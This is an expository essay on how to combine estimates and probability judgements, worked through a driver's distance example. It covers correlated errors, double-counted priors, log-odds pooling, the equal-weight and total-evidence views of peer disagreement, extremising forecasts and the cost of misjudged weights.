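If she learned the road from the same map, her error correlates with each friend's as much as theirs correlate with one another, so the best average gives each of the five estimates a weight of one-fifth. The shared error adds 100 to the variance of any weighted average of the five, so she can't reduce it by changing the weights. The best average is still 124, as it would be if the five errors were independent, but its SD is 12.6 instead of 8.9.

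With a correlation of 0.25 among the others, the two cases move apart as the crowd grows:

| Number of other people | Effective number | Own weight (SD of result, km) if own errors are independent of theirs | Own weight (SD of result, km) if one shares their errors equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 (14.1) | 0.50 (15.8) |
| 4 | 2.3 | 0.30 (11.0) | 0.20 (12.6) |
| 9 | 3 | 0.25 (10.0) | 0.10 (11.4) |
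| 99 | 3.9 | 0.20 (9.1) | 0.01 (10.1) |
| Endless | 4 | 0.20 (8.9) | 0 (10.0) |

Someone who dismisses a consensus as an echo chamber therefore also needs to show that they are outside it. A person who had the same teachers and reads the same books as everyone else should be less certain of the consensus, but still give their own estimate no more weight than anyone else's.

*When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?*, by Ihsine and Ihsine (2026), compares a human's recorded first estimate of the work required for each of 145 completed software projects with predictions from three statistical models. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.92 with one another, so the three predictions together were worth little more than one. The human's errors had correlations of only 0.31 to 0.34 with the models' errors. The human was also far more accurate, and giving all four estimates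 equal weight nearly doubled the average error compared with using the human's alone.

### Weights for two sources with correlated errors

Most real cases fall between fully independent errors and equally shared ones. Bates and Granger published the weights for two correlated sources in a 1969 paper on airline passenger forecasts, later reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010). In *Combining forecasts*, Clemen (1989) counts them among the first to develop a general method for combining forecasts optimally.

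The derivation follows the one for independent errors, except that the variance of the weighted average has an extra term, 2w(1 − w)rσ₁σ₂. Setting the slope to zero gives:

w = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here w is the weight on the first source, and r is the correlation between the two errors. When r is 0, w is the inverse-variance weight.

The formula also covers a driver who partly shares her friends' errors. If her error correlates at 0.1 with each of her four friends' errors, and theirs still correlate at 0.25 with one another, her own estimate gets a weight of 0.27. That weight falls to 0.20 if the correlation between her error and each of theirs is 0.25, and to zero if it is about 0.44.

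Past that point, her weight is negative. To see how this can make sense, suppose the driver (SD 20, estimate 100) talks to one better-informed friend (SD 10, estimate 130). If their errors are independent, her own weight is 0.2 and the answer is 124. If the correlation is 0.5, her weight is zero and she should adopt 130. This happens, for example, when her own figure is just her friend's figure, misremembered, so that it contains her friend's error plus some noise. With a correlation of 0.8, her weight is minus one-third:

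−1/3 × 100 + 4/3 × 130 = 140

The combined estimate is above her friend's 130, the higher of the two estimates. With a correlation this high, the two usually err in the same direction, and the driver usually errs by more. Since her figure is the lower one, both are probably too low. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, show that the less accurate source gets a negative weight whenever the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller SD to the larger, which here is 10 ÷ 20.

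In theory, the correction lowers the SD from her friend's 10 to 8.9, the same as if the errors were independent. But to benefit, the driver would have to know the correlation very accurately, because a correlation of 0.7 would give an answer of 135 and one of 0.9 would give 147. Radchenko and colleagues find the weights least stable when the correlation is near 1 and the two SDs are nearly equal, because a small change in either SD can then flip a weight from strongly positive to strongly negative.

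Using estimated correlations to set the weights can make a combined forecast much worse, as happened with the economic forecasts. In one case, Clemen and Winkler estimated the variances and correlations from only five past forecasts. The four models predicted growth of between 3.3% and 8.5%, but the weights ran from −2.4 to 3.4 and gave a combined forecast of −9.0%. Actual growth was 6.8%. Even with twenty past forecasts, weights that ignored the correlations did better than weights that took account of them, and reduced the average absolute error by 9%. The correlations were real, but the estimates of them were too poor to use.

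Bates and Granger suggested weighting forecasts by past accuracy and ignoring the dependence between them, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research on combining forecasts. Radchenko and colleagues think forecasters needn't ignore dependence entirely. The usual practice is to set negative weights to zero, but in their tests on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, a different cut-off, sometimes below zero, often did better.

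The driver can do this informally. If her friends share sources, she should count them as fewer independent opinions, and if she shares those sources too, she should also give her own estimate less weight. But she shouldn't choose an estimate outside the range of everyone's, including her own, unless she has a long record of how their errors and hers are correlated.

### Evidence that gets counted more than once

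Correlations are hard to estimate from past errors, but the driver may know why her friends' errors are correlated. Clemen's *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987) studies opinions that are dependent because the experts share information. If the driver can identify what her friends share, she can often correct for the overlap exactly by counting the shared information only once.

Suppose all five people, not only the driver, know that towns suggested for day trips are typically 90 kilometres away (SD 20), and each has equally precise private evidence. The driver then reports 95 instead of 100, and her friends' reports average 110 instead of 130. Taken at face value, the five reports have equal precision and average 107. But that average gives half the weight to the fact about day trips, which is only one of six equally good pieces of evidence.

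To correct this, she adds up the reports weighted by their precisions and takes away the four extra copies of the prior. Each report has a precision of 0.005, and the prior has a precision of 0.0025:

(0.005 × 95 + 4 × 0.005 × 110 − 4 × 0.0025 × 90) ÷ (5 × 0.005 − 4 × 0.0025) = 1.775 ÷ 0.015 = 118.3

This is the answer she got earlier by combining the fact about day trips directly with everyone's private evidence. It is higher than both her own report and her friends' average because each person's evidence alone justified only a small move from 90, while the evidence of all five together justifies a larger one. The correction also raises the SD of the result from 6.3 to 8.2.

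The driver may not know her friends' prior. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, a paper by Palley and Soll, proposes asking each person to also guess the average of everyone else's answers. In this example, a friend whose private evidence points to 130 reports 110. Since 110 is her best estimate, she expects other people's private evidence to point there too, and she expects them to average it with the 90 they all know. So she guesses that their reports will average 100. Her guess is lower than her report because the shared information is lower. A driver who knows how precise the shared and private evidence are can calculate the 90 from those two numbers.

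In one of Palley and Soll's experiments, people estimated the biases of 72 coins from shared and private information that the researchers controlled. Their answers still tended to be too close to 50%, possibly because they already believed that coins are fair. The correction worked less well for heavily biased coins. A shared prior from outside the experiment can affect both people's answers and their guesses about others' answers.

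A consensus can also contain the driver's own estimate. If someone tells her that the five people in the car average 124, and she then gives this figure a weight of 0.8 and her own 100 a weight of 0.2, she gets 119.2. Her estimate has had a total weight of 0.36, because a fifth of the 124 was already hers. She should either adopt 124 or take herself out of it first:

(5 × 124 − 100) ÷ 4 = 130

The formula for correlated sources gives the same result. Her error has a correlation of 0.45 with the error of an average that includes her, which is exactly the ratio of the two SDs, so her estimate gets no additional weight. The subtraction is harder if her friends heard her say "100" before they answered, because she can't remove her influence on their answers without knowing how far each of them moved.

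She can subtract a bias that all her friends share only if she knows its size. If she knows that they overestimate distances by 10 kilometres, she can change their 130 to 120, making the combined estimate 116. If she knows only that they probably share some bias, in either direction, with an SD of 10, she should add 100 to the variance of their average. If she has the same bias, her weights stay the same and only her confidence should fall.

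Close agreement among her friends doesn't rule out such a bias. The shared part of the error moves all their figures together, so they differ only because of the private part, which has an SD of 17.3 kilometres when the correlation is 0.25. If she worked out the SD of their average from that spread, she would get 8.7 kilometres instead of the correct 13.2. The higher the correlation, the more closely they agree and the more she would overrate them. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examines data from experts whose answers could later be checked and finds that agreement among experts does not predict how well a panel performs.

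### When the consensus is far away

Suppose again that everyone's errors are independent, but the four friends average 300 kilometres. With known variances, the driver's weights are the same as before:

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 300 = 260

The SD is still 8.9 kilometres, so she should be about 95% confident that the town is between 242 and 278 kilometres away. That is hard to believe, because it would mean that she had missed by eight of her SDs and her friends by four of theirs.

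The calculation leaves out how improbable the gap itself is. The variance of the difference between two independent estimates is the sum of their variances, 400 + 100, so its SD is 22.4. Her friends' original figure of 130 was 1.3 SDs from hers, and a gap at least that large should occur about 18% of the time. A figure of 300 is 8.9 SDs away, and the chance of such a gap is less than one in a billion billion. Any reasonable doubt about her assumptions, however small, is more probable than that. (Correlated errors among the friends don't help much. With a correlation of 0.25, the gap is still 8.3 SDs.)

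She may therefore decide that she doesn't know the variances. Suppose everyone's SD could be wrong by the same unknown factor, and she is about as sure of that factor as ten past errors would make her. Under the usual prior for an unknown variance, the variance of her combined estimate becomes 80 × (10 + Q) ÷ 9, where Q is the square of the gap measured in SDs. For a figure of 130, Q is 1.8 and her SD rises to 10.2. For a figure of 300, Q is 80 and her SD rises to 28.3, but her combined estimate is still 260 because multiplying both variances by the same factor doesn't change their ratio. Clemen and Winkler use a more general version for their economic forecasts, with uncertainty about every variance and correlation. Their combined forecast is also a weighted average, with weights that depend on past errors and prior beliefs, not on how far apart the current forecasts are.

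Distance changes the weights if she doubts one source in particular. She might think there is a 5% chance that her friends are talking about a different town with a similar name, in which case their average has an SD of 200 instead of 10. Allowing for this mix-up gives their error a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large errors are much more common than on a bell curve. After she hears their figure, she can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of a mix-up. If they say 130, the probability falls to 1.4%, and her estimate is still about 124. If they say 160, it rises to 17%, and her estimate is 140. At 180, a mix-up is more likely than not, and her estimate falls back to 116. At 200 or 300, she is nearly certain that they mean another town, and her estimate is about 102.

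As her friends' figure gets further from her own, the driver moves towards it, but only up to a point, after which she moves back towards her own. GiveWell's adjusted values for bold claims rose and then fell in the same way when the error grew in proportion to the claim. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review proofs that with suitable heavy tails, a source's influence can vanish entirely as the source moves further from the others. A normal error with its own unknown variance also has heavy tails overall, so the driver gets a similar result if she is unsure about her friends' SD separately from her own. Cooke reports that real experts' percentage errors are "very fat tailed", which makes heavy tails a more realistic assumption than the bell curve.

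Meta-analysis, the statistical combination of separate studies, has another standard remedy. A random-effects analysis assumes that each source differs from the overall average by more than its own random error, and adds the same between-source variance to every source. With only two sources, a common estimate of this extra variance is half of what remains after subtracting the expected squared gap from the actual squared gap:

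between-source variance = (gap² − σ₁² − σ₂²) ÷ 2

A negative result counts as zero. For a figure of 130, the extra variance is 200, so the driver's variance becomes 600 and her friends' becomes 300. The weight on her own estimate rises to one-third, and the combined estimate is 120. For a figure of 300, the extra variance is 19,750. The original variances of 400 and 100 are small by comparison, so the weights are almost equal and the combined estimate is 201, with an SD of 100.

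| What the driver assumes | Result if friends say 130 (SD) | Result if friends say 300 (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Known variances | 124 (8.9) | 260 (8.9) |
| Everyone's SD may be wrong by the same factor | 124 (10.2) | 260 (28.3) |
| 5% chance that the friends mean another town | 124 (9.6) | 102 (19.9) |
| Extra variance between two sources | 120 (14.1) | 201 (100) |

If her friends say 130, the driver's choice among these assumptions hardly matters. If they say 300, the answers differ by almost 160 kilometres because each assumption explains the gap differently. The random-effects answer also depends on what counts as a source. If she treats her friends as four separate sources who each said 300, adding the same variance to all five people's estimates leaves their weights equal, and her combined estimate is again 260, with an SD of 40.

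The heavy-tailed assumption favours her only because she allowed for a gross mistake by her friends but not by herself. If she had allowed for one of her own and not one of theirs, she would have moved almost all the way to 300. If both she and her friends could have the wrong town in mind, her belief should have two peaks, one near 100 and one near 300, and the average of the two would be a distance she thinks is almost certainly wrong.

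The right height for each peak depends on whether her friends could all have made the same mistake. If each of the five people has an independent 5% chance of a mix-up, the chance that all four friends are mixed up is about 1 in 160,000, and even then they would probably not agree on 300. She is much more likely to be the one who is mixed up. But if one friend looked up the town and told the other three, a single mix-up would explain all four answers, and it is just as likely as one of her own. She should ask them how they got their figure before she decides how much fuel to buy.

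## What changes when people disagree about a probability?

The driver also wants to know whether a bridge on her route will be open tomorrow. Her credence that it will be open is 0.8, and a friend's is 0.3. The case for inverse-variance weighting doesn't justify treating these as two estimates of one quantity and averaging them to 0.55, because a credence is not a noisy measurement with a known variance.

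That case began with estimates that equal the truth on average. The truth about the bridge is 1 if it is open and 0 if closed. If it is open, every credence below 1 is too low, so credences could average 1 only if everyone were certain. Uncertain people's errors therefore all go in the same direction, and averaging can't cancel them. If a hundred people each say 0.8, their average is 0.8, however much they know collectively.

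A credence also has no separate variance that could serve as its weight. One estimate of 100 kilometres may have an SD of 5 kilometres and another an SD of 50, so the two would get different weights. If the driver is well calibrated, 80% of the statements to which she gives 0.8 are true. The expected squared distance between her 0.8 and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false) is then 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. This figure is the same for every well-calibrated person who says 0.8, so we can't use it to tell how many clues she has or whether her friend has seen the same ones.

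### Adding log odds

The driver can do better by working out how strong the evidence behind each credence must be. Suppose she and her friend both start from a prior of 0.5, and each then learns something different about the bridge. The odds of a statement with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a credence of 0.8 means odds of 4. By Bayes' rule:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the bridge will be open, divided by its probability if the bridge will be closed. The driver's odds rose from 1 to 4, so her evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4. Her friend's odds fell from 1 to 0.43, so his evidence points towards closure.

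Their likelihood ratios multiply if the two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. This means that for someone who already knew whether the bridge would be open, one person's evidence would be no help in predicting the other's. Each person's likelihood ratio is their own odds divided by the prior odds, so:

combined odds = prior odds × (her odds ÷ prior odds) × (his odds ÷ prior odds) = her odds × his odds ÷ prior odds

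Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

combined log odds = her log odds + his log odds − prior log odds

The subtraction removes the extra copy of the prior, as it did in the car example, where everyone knew how far away day-trip towns usually are. With n people, there are n − 1 extra copies.

A prior of 0.5 has log odds of zero, so there is nothing to subtract. If both people say 0.8, the combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16, which is a credence of 0.94. If one says 0.8 and the other 0.3, the combined odds are 4 × 0.43 = 1.71, a credence of 0.63. Averaging the two credences would give 0.8 in the first case and 0.55 in the second.

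Counting days gives the same answers. Suppose the bridge is open on 500 days out of 1,000. Evidence like the driver's turns up on 80% of open days and 20% of closed ones. If her friend has separate evidence of the same strength, both have it on 320 open days and 20 closed ones. So the bridge is open on 320 of the 340 days when both say 0.8, or 94%.

The rule needs no separate weights if both people are well calibrated, because people with weak evidence will give probabilities close to the prior. The 0.8 counts for more than the 0.3 because it is further from 0.5 in log odds (1.39 against −0.85). If a friend who knows nothing about the bridge says 0.5, the driver stays at 0.8, whereas averaging the two probabilities would give 0.65.

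*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) defends this multiplication of odds as a simple substitute for full Bayesian updating. It illustrates a different prior with three friends planning a beach day in Southern California, who all know that 80% of days there are sunny. If all three say 0.8 for Saturday, nobody has learned anything about Saturday in particular, and they should stay at 0.8. Multiplying their odds without removing the surplus priors would give 0.985. If only two of them shared their credences and both said 0.7, the combined credence would be 0.58, lower than either one's, because each has found some evidence against sunshine.

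A similar correction works for a friend with a known bias. In another of their examples, a basketball fan is too optimistic about his team. If a listener thinks the fan says 0.6 when he has no evidence either way, the listener can divide the fan's odds by 1.5 (the odds for a probability of 0.6) before using them.

### When two people who say 0.8 should stay there

Suppose the driver and her friend both say 0.8 because they have read the same notice, which gives the bridge an 80% chance of being open. Their agreement should leave the driver at about 0.8, because multiplying the notice's likelihood ratio of 4 by itself would count the notice twice. If they share only part of their evidence, they should count that part once. For example, if the shared evidence doubles the odds and each person's private evidence doubles them again, the combined odds are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which is a credence of 0.89.

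People with the same evidence can still learn from each other's agreement if they might have misread that evidence. Easwaran and colleagues take an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor works out a drug dose. Allowing for mistakes in her arithmetic, she is 97% confident in her answer. An equally qualified colleague independently gets the same dose and is 96% confident in it. Averaging would lower her confidence slightly, but multiplying their odds (about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1) raises it above 99.8%. That seems right, because two people who make separate mistakes rarely arrive at the same wrong dose. In the driver's case, her friend's agreement makes it less likely that she misread the notice, but most of her doubt is about the bridge, which her friend's reading of the notice can't settle.

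Even entirely separate evidence doesn't always justify 0.94. Suppose the driver and her friend at first consider every long-run frequency of the bridge being open, from 0 to 1, equally likely. The driver then sees it open on three mornings out of three. Bayes' rule gives a probability of (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.8 that it will be open tomorrow. Her friend sees it open on three other mornings out of three and also says 0.8. Together they have seen it open on six mornings out of six, which gives 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875. If each had instead seen it open on 79 mornings out of 98, both would still say 0.8, but their pooled records would give about 0.80.

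The two records come from different mornings, but they are not conditionally independent given whether the bridge is open tomorrow, because both bear on tomorrow only as evidence about the long-run frequency. The driver and her friend should therefore multiply their full distributions over that frequency instead of their odds for tomorrow. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) builds on Franz Dietrich's proof that, for opinions about an objective chance, the multiplicative rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

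| Why both people say 0.8 | Combined credence |
|---|---|
| Separate evidence about tomorrow | 0.94 |
| Half of each person's evidence is shared | 0.89 |
| Three open mornings out of three each | 0.88 |
| 79 open mornings out of 98 each | 0.80 |
| Both read the same notice | 0.80 |

Averaging gives 0.8 in every row, and the log-odds rule gives 0.94 unless the driver adjusts it for what she and her friend share. She can't tell from the credences alone which row applies, so she has to ask her friend why he says 0.8.

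### The equal weight view and the total evidence view

Philosophers have mostly discussed disagreements between epistemic peers. Here, a peer is someone the driver thought, before the disagreement, was as likely as she was to be right on the question. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, on which she should still think her peer as likely to be right as she is.

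Elga argues that denying this leads to an absurdity. Suppose the driver and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and she has no reason at the start to think either of them is the better judge. Suppose also that whenever they disagree, she is entitled to be 70% confident that she is right. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about 70 of them. She could then conclude that she is the better judge without learning which horse won any of the races. Elga argues that this would be absurd even if she really were the better judge, because she has only compared her opinions with her friend's.

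Many writers take equal weight to mean averaging. In the standard example, one person is as confident that a statement is true as the other is that it is false. Their probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.2. Averaging gives 0.5, but so does multiplying the odds, or any other rule that treats the two people alike and the statement and its negation alike. Easwaran and colleagues think these symmetrical examples have misled philosophers about the general case.

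In its general form, Elga's view is that the driver should adopt the credence she would have thought right before working through the question, supposing that she and her friend would react to it as they did. This is not the same as simply averaging their credences, and it also applies when they agree. If she would have expected two separate reports of 0.8 to be much more common when the bridge is open than when it is closed, her friend's 0.8 can raise her credence from 0.8 to 0.94. But if she knew that they would both be reading the same notice, her credence stays at 0.8.

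The general form also handles absurd answers. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280, the first needn't treat the two answers as equally likely, because before doing the sum she would have said that an answer that struck her as absurd was probably wrong. But the view now gives no number until she supplies these prior judgements, so it is harder both to refute and to use.

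Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores what the evidence supports. Suppose that two people have the same evidence, which supports a credence of 0.2. One of them reads it correctly and says 0.2, and the other misreads it and says 0.8. Equal weight moves both to 0.5. Kelly agrees that both should move, but finds it implausible that they should move equally far when only one of them made a mistake. In another case, the evidence supports 0.3, but both people misread it and say 0.7 and 0.9. They compare notes and settle on 0.8, which on the equal weight view is now the reasonable credence. (Multiplying their odds would be worse still, since it gives 0.95.)

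On Kelly's total evidence view, a reasonable credence depends on both the original evidence and other people's opinions of it, which are further evidence. In the case of 0.2 against 0.8, both people should end up somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5, but there is no general formula for the exact value. The more peers have independently judged the evidence, the more their opinions count and the less the original evidence does. Kelly argues that a mathematician who has found a valid proof should become less confident in it if her colleagues, consulted separately, all call it unsound.

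The two views often agree when people have separate evidence. Suppose two spectators at a close finish each think a different horse won. Each has an impression the other lacks, and the two impressions together favour neither horse, so Kelly also recommends suspending judgement. The same reasoning supports 0.63 for the driver and her friend with credences of 0.8 and 0.3, provided that both have read their own evidence correctly, because the log-odds rule recovers the total evidence from the two credences. If they both say 0.8 after reading the same notice, then on Kelly's view 0.8 is right only if the notice supports it.

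Kelly also has a good answer to the argument from absurdity. The total evidence view doesn't allow the driver to be 70% confident in herself whenever she disagrees with her friend, because sometimes he will be the one who has read the evidence better. She can also sometimes learn from their disagreements that he is not her peer. If he spends a semester defending his opinions with flimsy arguments, it may be reasonable for her to trust his judgment less, even though her only evidence comes from the questions they disagree about.

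The best defense of equal weight is that people who have misread the evidence usually can't tell. The person who says 0.8 in Kelly's first case may feel as sure as the person who says 0.2. Kelly accepts this, but argues that a difference can matter even if it is hard to detect. That seems correct about what the evidence supports, but it doesn't help either person decide what to do next. They can reread the evidence together, which may show who was wrong. Elga's advice is the better guide until they do, or if rereading settles nothing, because they then have only their information about each other's reliability.

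### Averaging against multiplying

Linear pooling averages people's credences with fixed weights, and multiplicative pooling multiplies their odds. Easwaran and colleagues see the core of equal weight as the condition that swapping two people's credences leaves the answer unchanged, and both methods can satisfy it. They differ in how well they fit with Bayesian updating.

Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, show that averaging can conflict with it. In their example, two people have credences about two statements, which could be that a bridge is open and that a ferry is running:

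| | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge open, ferry running | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Bridge open, ferry not running | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Bridge closed, ferry running | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| Bridge closed, ferry not running | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.225 |

Ana and Ben then learn that the bridge is open. If they have already averaged their credences, their new credence that the ferry is running is 0.325 ÷ 0.55 = 0.59. If they learn about the bridge before they average, Ana's credence in the ferry becomes 0.33 and Ben's becomes 0.69, and the average is 0.51. The two results differ, even though the order in which they learn the same facts shouldn't matter.

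The answers differ because Ben gave the open bridge a probability of 0.8 and Ana gave it only 0.3. Averaging before updating gives Ben's opinion about the ferry more weight, because he predicted the bridge better, while averaging after updating gives both opinions equal weight. Multiplying their credences row by row and rescaling gives 0.52 in either order.

A defender of equal weight could settle for approximate averaging. Jehle and Fitelson find versions that always respect Bayesian updating, but these must miss the midpoint by more than 0.06 on at least one statement in this example, and by more than 0.1 in other examples. The two people also can't end with identical credences while moving equally far. The alternative is Elga's general form of equal weight, which Jehle and Fitelson note would meet their requirement automatically because it is a kind of Bayesian updating. Their result therefore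 counts against averaging, but not against treating peers equally.

The result of averaging also depends on the order in which a person meets others. Suppose someone with a credence of 0.3 meets people with credences of 0.5 and 0.8, and moves halfway each time. She ends at 0.6 if she meets the 0.5 first and at 0.525 if she meets the 0.8 first. She can avoid this by keeping count of how many opinions her credence already includes and weighting each new one so that all count equally, which would take her to 0.533. Multiplying the odds gives 0.63 in any order, without a count.

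Easwaran and colleagues object mainly that an average can never lie outside the range of the credences that go into it, whereas they argue that an updated credence sometimes should. Suppose the driver's friend is more likely to say 0.8 when Horse A has won than when it has lost. Hearing him say 0.8 is then evidence that Horse A won, so it should raise the driver's credence whatever it was before, even if it was already 0.8.

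This shows that her credence should rise but not by how much, and multiplicative pooling can easily raise it too far. If jurors are independent and each is right 80% of the time, ten unanimous votes for guilt are exactly as strong as a split of 1,010 to 1,000, because only the difference between the two sides matters. Easwaran and colleagues defend this as correct under these assumptions. But 2,010 such jurors should split about 1,608 to 402, and a split of 1,010 to 1,000 is 33 SDs from that. Anyone who saw that split should stop believing that the jurors are independent and 80% reliable, just as the driver should doubt her SDs when her friends say 300 kilometres. Easwaran and colleagues offer the rule only as a heuristic, and say that people need to modify it when they share evidence or have influenced one another.

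### Whether to let a peer decide

In *A Pragmatic Argument against Equal Weighting*, Nissan-Rozen and Spectre argue that fixed weights fail even with one statement and one peer. Suppose the driver's credence that the bridge is open is 0.5. She can accept a bet that pays 1 if the bridge is open and nothing otherwise, turn it down and receive 0.2 for certain, or let her friend choose for her. He wants what is best for her, but will act on his own credence, which she thinks is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. She gives his opinion the same weight as her own, so learning his credence would move hers to 0.7 or 0.3.

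If she accepts the bet herself, she expects to get 0.5. If she lets her friend choose, there is a 50% chance that he is at 0.9 and accepts, which is worth 0.7 to her, and a 50% chance that he is at 0.1 and takes the 0.2. She then expects 0.45 on average, so she would pay up to 0.05 to keep the choice. Nissan-Rozen and Spectre think this contradicts calling him a peer, because if his judgement is as good as hers, she should be happy to let him decide in return for a small payment. They prove that for any fixed weight strictly between 0 and 1, there is some bet where she would pay to make the decision herself and another where she would pay to have him make it, unless she is certain that he agrees with her. They conclude that the weight on a person's opinion must depend on what the opinion turns out to be.

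They anticipate the objection that people rarely have credences about other people's credences, and reply that a good rule for people who lack them should be consistent with what people who have them ought to do. That is reasonable, but the principle about letting a peer decide is harder to defend. The driver in the example breaks no law of probability when she refuses to let a friend with a credence of 0.1 decide. She refuses because he would act on his opinion alone, whereas she would act on both opinions and still take the bet at 0.3.

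A perfect Bayesian can refuse for the same reason. Suppose the driver has evidence that takes her from 0.5 to 0.8, and her friend has separate, stronger evidence that takes him to either 0.9 or 0.1. She expects 0.8 from accepting the same bet herself and 0.77 from letting him choose. She would pay to keep the choice even though he is better informed, because he would choose without her evidence. Nissan-Rozen and Spectre assume that both people have the same evidence, but the calculation is the same if they have separate readings of it instead of separate evidence. The bet alone therefore doesn't refute averaging. The conclusion about weights still looks right for another reason. The log-odds rule doesn't move people a fixed share of the distance either. Someone at 0.4 who hears 0.9 moves to 0.86, nearly the whole way, but someone at 0.8 who hears 0.5 doesn't move at all.

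### Why forecasters push averages away from 0.5

People who combine many probability forecasts often average them and then extremise the result, which means moving it towards 0 or 1. The log-odds rule explains why this can help. If n forecasters start from 0.5 and have separate evidence, the right log odds are the sum of theirs, which is n times their average. If they all have the same evidence, the right log odds are the average. Most groups share some of their evidence, so the right multiple of the average should usually be between 1 and n.

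In 2014, Ville Satopää and co-authors proposed a logit model for this purpose ("logit" means log odds). It assumes that each forecaster's log odds are those the best available information would support, shrunk towards zero by a common factor, plus random noise. To undo the shrinkage, the method averages the forecasters' log odds, applies a multiplier estimated from past questions with known answers, and converts the result back to a probability. If four forecasters all say 0.7, for example, a multiplier of 1 gives 0.7, a multiplier of 2 gives 0.84, and a multiplier of 4, which would be right if their evidence were entirely separate, gives 0.97.

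Averaging probabilities directly is another reason to extremise the result. The average of 0.99 and 0.6 is 0.795, but averaging their log odds gives 0.92, because moving from 0.9 to 0.99 takes much more evidence than moving from 0.51 to 0.6. Noise also pulls an average of probabilities towards the middle, because a forecaster whose evidence supports 0.95 can be at most 0.05 too high but can be too low by much more.

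Extremising away from 0.5 can give a badly wrong forecast when the prior is far from 0.5. Suppose an event happens 5% of the time, and two forecasters with separate evidence both say 10%. The log-odds rule, with the surplus prior removed, gives 19%. Doubling their average log odds without removing the prior gives 1.2%, which is below the 5% prior even though both forecasters found evidence for the event.

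The right multiplier can also be below 1. If forecasters with identical evidence say 0.9 for events that happen only 75% of the time, their odds should be 3 instead of 9, so the right multiplier for their log odds is 0.5. A multiplier that works for cautious forecasters with separate evidence would make these forecasts even more overconfident.

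## If reliabilities are uncertain, is it better to weight, to average equally or to pick one opinion?

The driver reached 124 kilometres because she knew that her friends' average had a quarter of her own variance. If she doesn't know the variances, she can split the difference between 100 and 130, or pick the figure she trusts more. With the variances from the example, splitting the difference gives 115 kilometres with an SD of 11.2, adopting her friends' figure gives 130 with an SD of 10, and inverse-variance weighting gives 124 with an SD of 8.9. (Averaging here means giving equal weight to the two figures, not to the five people.)

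### When averaging beats picking one estimate

The average of two independent, unbiased estimates has a variance of (σ₁² + σ₂²) ÷ 4. Someone who keeps their own estimate has a variance of σ₁², so averaging is better whenever:

(σ₁² + σ₂²) ÷ 4 < σ₁², which means σ₂² < 3σ₁²

A person should therefore average their opinion with someone else's rather than ignore it, unless the other person's variance is more than three times their own (an SD more than 1.73 times as large). The limit is this high because averaging halves both errors, which cuts their variances to a quarter. This removes three-quarters of the person's own variance, σ₁², and adds a quarter of the other person's, so the two changes cancel when the other person's variance is 3σ₁².

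The same limit applies to adopting the other figure. The variance of the driver's estimate is four times that of her friends' average, so adopting 130 beats splitting the difference. With three friends the ratio would be three, and the two strategies would do equally well. Splitting the difference with a group is therefore worse than adopting its average if the group has more than three members, all independent and as accurate as oneself.

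Someone who knows the variances can do better by weighting than by averaging equally or picking one opinion, but not by much. If they average when the larger variance is less than three times the smaller, and otherwise pick the better source, the SD of their estimate is never more than about 15% above the best possible.

### What a wrong weight costs

The driver's variance of 80 + 500(w − 0.2)², where w is the weight on her own estimate, is one case of a general rule. For any two independent, unbiased estimates, the variance is smallest at the inverse-variance weight, and the coefficient of w² is σ₁² + σ₂². For a weight that is wrong by d:

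variance = smallest possible variance + d² × (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Each of the driver's strategies amounts to choosing a weight, so this formula applies to all of them. Adopting her friends' figure is a mistake of 0.2 in the weight and adds 20 to the minimum variance of 80. Splitting the difference is a mistake of 0.3 and adds 45, and ignoring her friends is a mistake of 0.8 and adds 320. Small mistakes add little variance because the formula squares them.

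Bednarik and Schultze (2015) use this kind of calculation in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* to study a judge with one adviser. The judge knows roughly how their variances compare, but misjudges the ratio by some factor. Suppose the average of the driver's friends is really four times as precise as her own estimate, but she overrates herself by a factor of three and thinks it is only 1.33 times as precise. She gives her own estimate a weight of 0.43 and ends with an SD of 10.3, which is better than splitting the difference but slightly worse than adopting 130. Bednarik and Schultze find that picking beats weighting only in cases like this, where a person recognises a large difference in ability but severely underestimates it.

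Weighting does worse than averaging when the difference in ability is small or hard to detect. The cost formula shows how small the difference has to be. The table's second column gives the estimates of the variance ratio that lead to better weights than 0.5. The last column gives the number of past errors we would need from each of two people before weights calculated from those errors do better, on average, than equal weights. Here we assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed, and that they are all we know about the two people.

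| True ratio of the larger variance to the smaller | Estimated ratios for which weighting beats averaging | Past errors needed from each person |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 to 1.4 | about 120 |
| 1.5 | 1 to 2.3 | 23 |
| 2 | 1 to 5 | 7 |
| 3 | anything above 1 | 3 |

When one person's error variance is at least three times the other's, it is enough to know who is better, because even giving that person all the weight does at least as well as averaging equally. When the ratio is 1.2, a person needs a long record to improve on equal weights and would gain very little, because the SD of the equal average is less than half a percent above the lowest possible.

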